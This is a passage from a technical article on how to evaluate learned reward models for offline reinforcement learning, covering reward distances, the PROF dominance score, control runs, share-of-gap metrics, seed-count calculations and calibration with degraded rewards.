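|---|---|---|---|
| held-out accuracy or likelihood | no, only labels | no | none in general |
| EPIC | yes | no | upper bound for optimal policies |
| DARD | yes | yes, a model | none proved |
| STARC | yes | yes, at least samples | upper and lower bounds on ranking errors |

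Measuring a policy's return also requires the true reward. Off-policy evaluation avoids running the policy by estimating its return from previously recorded data. But Kaufmann and colleagues note that it still requires true rewards and can't separate errors in the reward model from failures of the optimiser.

When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large set of human labels. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a reward model is within 0.10 of the substitute, the reward model is at most 0.15 from the true reward. The evaluator still has to justify the 0.05 bound. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models learned by different methods, on the theory that a large cluster is more likely to be right, though models trained on similar data could share a mistake.

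There is little evidence on how well any of these measures predicts return after offline training. Gleave, Wulfe and their colleagues trained policies online, and Skalse and colleagues used optimal policies in their main comparison. The offline evidence suggests that performance on held-out preferences predicts return poorly. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, methods with clearly different likelihoods produced similar returns. On maze2d-medium, the least accurate of Shin and colleagues' reward models produced the second-best policies.

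On some datasets no reward distance could predict return. Negated rewards are at the maximum EPIC distance from the true reward, yet on hopper-medium ATAC did better with them than with the true reward. A poor correlation between EPIC distance and return on such a dataset would not be evidence against EPIC. A fair test would need a dataset and algorithm for which the choice of reward affects the trained policy's return.

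The choice of transitions also depends on the purpose of the comparison. The dataset's own transitions are the natural choice for predicting the return of an offline policy, since an offline learner sees no other reward labels. Testing whether the reward model can be reused elsewhere requires transitions from outside the dataset.

### Ranking rewards from one demonstration

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) ranks reward functions using only unlabelled recordings and one expert demonstration. A language model writes candidate reward functions as short programs, and each gets a *dominance score*. The score is based on the idea that a good reward should give the expert a higher return than both the other recordings and noisy copies of the expert's own trajectory.

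Let $\lambda$ be the expert's return under the candidate reward, raised by 1% of its size as a tolerance. With $N$ recordings and $M$ noisy copies, the score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\text{recordings with return}\le\lambda}{N}+\frac{\text{noisy copies with return}<\lambda}{M}\right)$$

Sun and colleagues make 10,000 noisy copies, then train IQL on the labels from the highest-scoring program. Its scores on nine D4RL walking-robot datasets total 724.8, compared with 692.4 for the true reward and 466.7 for behaviour cloning. On hopper-medium-replay it scores 96.6 and cloning scores 18.1, so the chosen program probably contains real information about the task. The method still uses the true reward a little, because its "expert" is the recording with the highest true return.

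These results show that the whole method can work, but not that a higher dominance score means a better reward. In their main results, Sun and colleagues don't compare the scores of different programs with the returns of policies trained on them. They do report that as the language model revises its programs for more rounds, performance first rises and then declines, even though the highest score can't fall because old programs stay in the pool. One round of revision worked best for the walking robots and two for a set of mazes. Near the top of the ranking, a program with an equal or higher score could therefore lead to worse policies.

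The formula also gives a perfect score to a constant reward. Suppose the expert's recording lasts 1,000 steps, no recording is longer, and the candidate gives 1 for every step. The expert's return is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 1,010. Every recording and every noisy copy earns at most 1,000, so the score is 1. A reward of zero everywhere gets 0.5. Setting $\lambda$ slightly below the expert's return would deny the constant reward its perfect score, because the noisy copies would no longer fall under the threshold. But it would also penalise a good reward whenever the dataset contains other trajectories as good as the expert's.

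## An evaluation design in which policy return is informative

A reward model intended for training policies has to be tested by training a policy, even if it predicts preferences well. That policy's return is informative if the evaluator also knows what return the same learner gets on the same data with the true reward and with labels that contain no information. Most parts of this test have been published, but in separate studies.

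| Part of the test | Error it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | blaming the reward model when the learner or the data is at fault | published practice |
| Zero, constant and random labels | crediting the reward model with what the learner achieves without it | published practice, rarely all three |
| Negated reward | keeping a dataset on which even misleading labels do no harm | published practice |
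| Behaviour cloning | mistaking a failed run on zero labels for sensitivity to the reward | published practice |
| Wide gap between true reward and controls | comparing reward models where no difference could show | published practice |
| Held-out likelihood | overlooking differences that do not affect the policy | published practice |
| Second algorithm | mistaking a quirk of one learner for a property of the reward model | published for the controls, a proposal for reward models |
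| Fresh data | overlooking errors outside the first dataset | published online, a proposal offline |
| Share of the gap | crediting the reward model with the dataset's contribution | proposal |
| Degraded true rewards | assuming that better rewards give better policies | proposal |

### Running the controls

The first run trains the offline learner on the true reward. If the learner fails even with that reward, as BEAR did on maze2d-medium, its returns can't be used to judge a reward model on that dataset.

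The uninformative controls are zeros, a constant and random numbers. An evaluator needs all three because any of them can be the strongest. In experiments by Li and colleagues, IQL scored 53.1 on hopper-medium with zeros and 59.0 with random labels. On hopper-random, AWR did best with a constant.

The choice of constant matters when episodes can end early, because its sign determines whether training favours long or short episodes. Normalisation can also ruin this control, because subtracting the mean turns every constant into zero, and rescaling a constant to the range from 0 to 1 means dividing zero by zero. The evaluator can avoid both problems by normalising the reward model's outputs first and using their average as the constant. The learner then gets the same average bonus or penalty per step as it does from the reward model, and no other information.

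Negated rewards contain information, so they don't belong among the uninformative controls. They are useful for checking that results fall in the expected order, with the true reward giving the highest return, the uninformative labels a lower one and the negated reward the lowest. The lever-pull results of Choi and colleagues follow this order. On hopper-medium, however, IQL did better with negated rewards than with the true reward, which is reason enough not to test reward models with IQL on that dataset.

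Comparing against behaviour cloning helps identify a gap in return that comes from unstable training. On hopper-expert, for example, cloning uses no reward yet does as well as IQL with the true reward, so IQL's low score with zero rewards doesn't show strong sensitivity to the reward.

Everything except the labels should stay the same across runs, including the algorithm's settings, the treatment of falls and the normalisation. Choi and colleagues took IQL's settings from an existing library and applied their usual rescaling to the wrong labels too. They also scored every run by the average of its last five policies, each tested in 50 episodes. A fixed scoring rule matters because learning curves fluctuate. For example, their method LiRE had a relatively low average on the sweep task, though they note that its best policy during training was competitive.

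### The share of the gap recovered

The results are easier to compare across tasks on a common scale. Let $J_{\text{control}}$ be the highest return among the three uninformative labels and behaviour cloning. Then

$$\text{share}=\frac{J_{\text{reward model}}-J_{\text{control}}}{J_{\text{true reward}}-J_{\text{control}}}$$

A share of 0 means the reward model did no better than the best control, and a share of 1 means it did as well as the true reward. Shin and colleagues use a similar scale but set zero at the return of a random policy, so the reward model's score includes whatever the learner gains from the recordings alone.

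On lever-pull, the true reward scores 98.5 and the best control scores 1.3. Choi and colleagues did not run a constant reward or cloning on this task, but both would probably have scored about the same as zero reward, because episodes have a fixed length and IQL with zero reward approximates cloning. The plain reward model, trained on separate pairs of segments, scores 50.5, so its share is (50.5 − 1.3) / (98.5 − 1.3) = 0.51. LiRE scores 95.7, a share of 0.97. The next table adds three of their other tasks, all with 500 preference labels.

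| Task | True reward | Best control | Plain model | LiRE | Share, plain model | Share, LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 67.2 | −0.05 | 0.72 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 79.1 | −0.03 | 1.42 |

On sweep-into, the plain model reaches 31% of the true reward's success rate, but its share is zero. A share above 1, like LiRE's on the last task, means only that the learner does better with the labels than with the true reward.

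The share becomes meaningless as the gap approaches zero. With IQL on hopper-medium, the gap is 57.4 − 59.0 = −1.6. A reward model whose policy scored 58.2 would get a share of 0.5, and a worse one whose policy scored 55.8 would get 2.0.

A small positive gap causes trouble too, because noise in the denominator distorts the ratio. If each of the three average returns has a standard error $e$, the gap is $G$ and the share is $s$, then the standard error of the share is roughly

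$$\frac{e}{G}\sqrt{1+s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

Suppose returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points and each average uses five seeds, so the standard error of each average, $e$, is 1.8. If the share is 0.5, its standard error is 0.02 for a gap of 97 points and 0.73 for a gap of 3. A true gap of 3 points would be measured as negative about 12% of the time.

Picking the best control introduces an upward bias. If three controls are equally good, the highest of their measured mean returns will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is half of a 3-point gap. Reporting shares only for wide gaps, with the raw returns beside them, is therefore safer.

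### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds per method needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suppose the gap is 3 points and $\sigma$ is 4. If one reward model closes the whole gap and another closes half of it, their returns differ by 1.5 points. Detecting that difference takes 15.7 × 16 / 2.25, or about 112 seeds for each reward model. At the 5.5 hours per run that Li and colleagues report, each reward model would take 616 hours of machine time. Doubling the gap cuts the number of seeds to a quarter.

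| Gap | Half the gap | Seeds per reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 112 |
| 6 | 3 | 28 |
| 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 24 | 12 | 2 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when that number is very small, so the last two rows need one or two more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, does the same calculation with a spread of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99.

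On lever-pull, the usual five or six seeds are more than enough to detect a difference of half the gap, which is 49 points. The plain model's reported spread is 8.6 points, so six seeds can detect a difference of about 15 points, or 0.16 on the share scale. Other tasks are noisier. On button-press-topdown, LiRE's spread is 19 points, so six seeds would reliably detect only differences of about 34 points, almost half the gap on that task.

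Two experiments on HalfCheetah show that, with only five seeds per group, an algorithm can appear to differ significantly from itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test on their learning curves gave p = 0.0016. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, made the same kind of comparison, also with five seeds per group, and got p = 0.031.

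Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm whose average returns over five seeds were 3,523 and 4,905. They calculated that a test with five seeds would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and a test with ten seeds 19% of the time. With ten seeds, they found a significant difference.

The formula needs an estimate of $\sigma$, and small pilot studies tend to underestimate it. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the formula gives 7 seeds after an unlucky pilot of five runs, when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds than the formula gives. They also recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, and a stricter threshold when there are several comparisons. Comparing every pair of five reward models takes ten comparisons, and dividing the 5%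 significance level by ten raises the number of seeds needed from 112 to 190.

The same formula can set the minimum gap for keeping a dataset. To detect a difference of $f$ on the share scale with $n$ seeds, the gap must be at least

$$G\ge\frac{\sigma}{f}\sqrt{\frac{15.7}{n}}$$

With ten seeds, a $\sigma$ of 4 and an $f$ of 0.25, the gap must be at least 20 points. A fixed cut-off, such as the 20% degradation that Shin and colleagues used, does not account for how noisy the returns are.

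### Calibrating with degraded rewards

A wide gap between a learner's return with a perfect reward and its return with a worthless one does not show that return can rank the reward models in between. On lever-pull, LiRE's success rate rises from 81.5% with 200 labels to 95.7% with 500 and 99.5% with 1,000. On dial-turn, where the gap is 59 points, the rates are 80.7%, 79.1% and 76.9%. Those differences are within the noise, and all three rates are above the true reward's 75.4%. More labels should give a better reward model, so success on dial-turn has probably stopped responding to reward model improvements in this range.

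An evaluator could check this before testing any reward model by degrading the true reward in known steps and confirming that the return falls at each step. Whether the check works depends on how the reward is degraded. Replacing half of all rewards with random draws from the dataset leaves the best policy unchanged when episodes have a fixed length, because a learner averages over many transitions and the average label is half the true reward plus a constant.

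A better choice is to mix the true reward $r$ with a fixed, unrelated function $g$ of the state and action, such as the output of an untrained neural network:

$$r_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,r+\lambda\,g$$

$g$ always gives the same output for the same state and action, so more data does not average it away. If $g$ has the same mean and spread as $r$ on the dataset and is uncorrelated with $r$ there, the mixtures correlate with the true reward as follows.

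| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 |

The evaluator trains the learner on each mixture, using several functions $g$ in case one happens to favour good behaviour. A steady fall in return supports using this learner and dataset to rank reward models. If the return stays flat until $\lambda$ reaches 0.5 and then collapses, the test can identify bad reward models but can't rank decent ones.

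In the closest published experiments, Choi and colleagues degraded the preference labels instead of the true reward, flipping up to 30% of the labels. LiRE's success fell less than the plain model's with the same linear score function. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30% of its labels flipped still beat the plain model with none flipped. They also varied the length of LiRE's ranked lists. On lever-pull, success was about 70% when each list used at most 10 of the 500 answers and 99.3% when a single list used them all. These results suggest that return on lever-pull follows the quality of the reward model. But when flipped labels leave the return unchanged, either the policy learner is insensitive to reward quality or the reward model is still accurate despite the noise. Degrading the true reward directly rules out the second explanation.

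### A second learner and fresh data

The second algorithm needs its own controls, because a dataset that is sensitive to reward quality with one algorithm may be useless with another. If the ranking of two reward models reverses when the algorithm changes, neither is better in general. Li and colleagues ran controls for five algorithms but tested no learned reward models, and Choi and colleagues compared reward models using only IQL.

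McKinney and colleagues call for more evaluations that train a new policy on a frozen reward model. Offline, the evaluator can do this by using the frozen model to relabel a second dataset, recorded by different policies, and training a policy on it. The two box-close datasets in Choi and colleagues' study would suit this test, because IQL responds strongly to the reward on both. Choi and colleagues learned a separate reward model for each dataset, so their results don't show how well a model learned on one would transfer to the other.

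Held-out likelihood, which Zhou and Biyik report alongside return, helps to interpret a failed transfer and is easy to compute once labels exist. If both the likelihood and the share drop on the new dataset, the reward model probably extrapolates badly. If only the share drops, the learner may be the cause, and the evaluator can check whether the reward model still assigns a higher return to the better policy.

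### Cost and selection

The controls take 605 hours per dataset before anyone has tested a reward model. At 5.5 hours per run, five kinds of label with ten seeds each take 275 hours, cloning adds 55, and a second algorithm adds another 275. Only the runs with the constant label depend on the reward model, so whoever releases a dataset could publish the other results once for everyone. Screening with three seeds each of the true reward and zeros takes 33 hours and would eliminate many datasets. The final controls then need fresh seeds, because choosing datasets with the widest measured gaps favours lucky runs.

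A more serious objection is that an average over only the datasets with wide gaps would exaggerate how much reward learning helps in practice, because on many of the discarded datasets a user could get a good policy without a reward model. The selected datasets can still be used to compare two reward models, but not to support general claims about the value of learning a reward. Evaluators can limit the problem by choosing datasets before they test any reward model and publishing the control scores for those they discard.

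Dataset selection can also favour a particular algorithm. If the screening uses only IQL, the selected datasets are ones on which IQL works well with the true reward, so methods developed for other learners may look worse than they are.

### Tasks with no true reward

Outside benchmarks, the true reward often has no formula. Scoring the policy by the learned reward is then circular, because the learner chose that policy for its high return under the same reward. In the Reacher experiment of Tien and colleagues, this scoring would have ranked the policy that spun the arm above the one that reached the target.

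An independent outcome measure avoids the circularity. Choi and colleagues had one author label 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task, and the simulator counted how often the trained policy pressed the button. The policy trained with the plain model succeeded 38.0% of the time, and the one trained with LiRE and its linear score function succeeded 90.7% of the time. Their screening does not cover the new dataset used here, so the controls and the share of the gap are unknown.

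Similar measures are possible on real robots. Zhou and Biyik learned reward models from recordings of five robot arms doing tasks such as putting a block in a bowl, labeled only as successes or failures. They compared the models by held-out likelihood and did not report policy returns for these tasks. Every comparison paired a success with a failure, so the likelihood does not show whether a model can rank two successful attempts. A policy test could train one policy on the learned reward and another with every reward set to zero, then count each policy's successes on the robot.

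For a task like a graceful backflip, people have to judge by watching pairs of clips, one from each of these two policies, without knowing which is which. The clips should come from several training seeds. If the judges prefer the learned reward's policy only half the time, there is no evidence that the reward model helped. Detecting a true preference rate of 60% takes about 194 independent judgments. The judges should be people who did not label the training comparisons, and they should see more than the labellers saw, such as a second camera angle, so that they do not share the labellers' blind spots.

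Disagreement among human judges also limits how well a reward model can predict their judgments. When Zhou and Biyik trained on crowd-sourced labels, none of their five methods predicted held-out labels well, probably because the annotators had different preferences. Measuring how often the judges agree would show how high a score is possible.

The zero, constant, random-label and cloning controls still work without a true reward, and reversing every preference label before training the reward model gives a substitute for the negated reward. If judges can't tell the policy trained with reversed labels from the one trained with the original labels, the reward probably isn't affecting the learned policy.

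Without a formula for the task's true reward, the control run with that reward isn't possible, so a low score stays ambiguous and the share of the gap can't be calculated. A different task that has a reward formula and uses the same recordings, such as moving the robot's hand to a marked spot, can partly replace this control. If the learner masters that task with its true reward, it can at least learn from rewards on this data, although the task people care about may still be harder.
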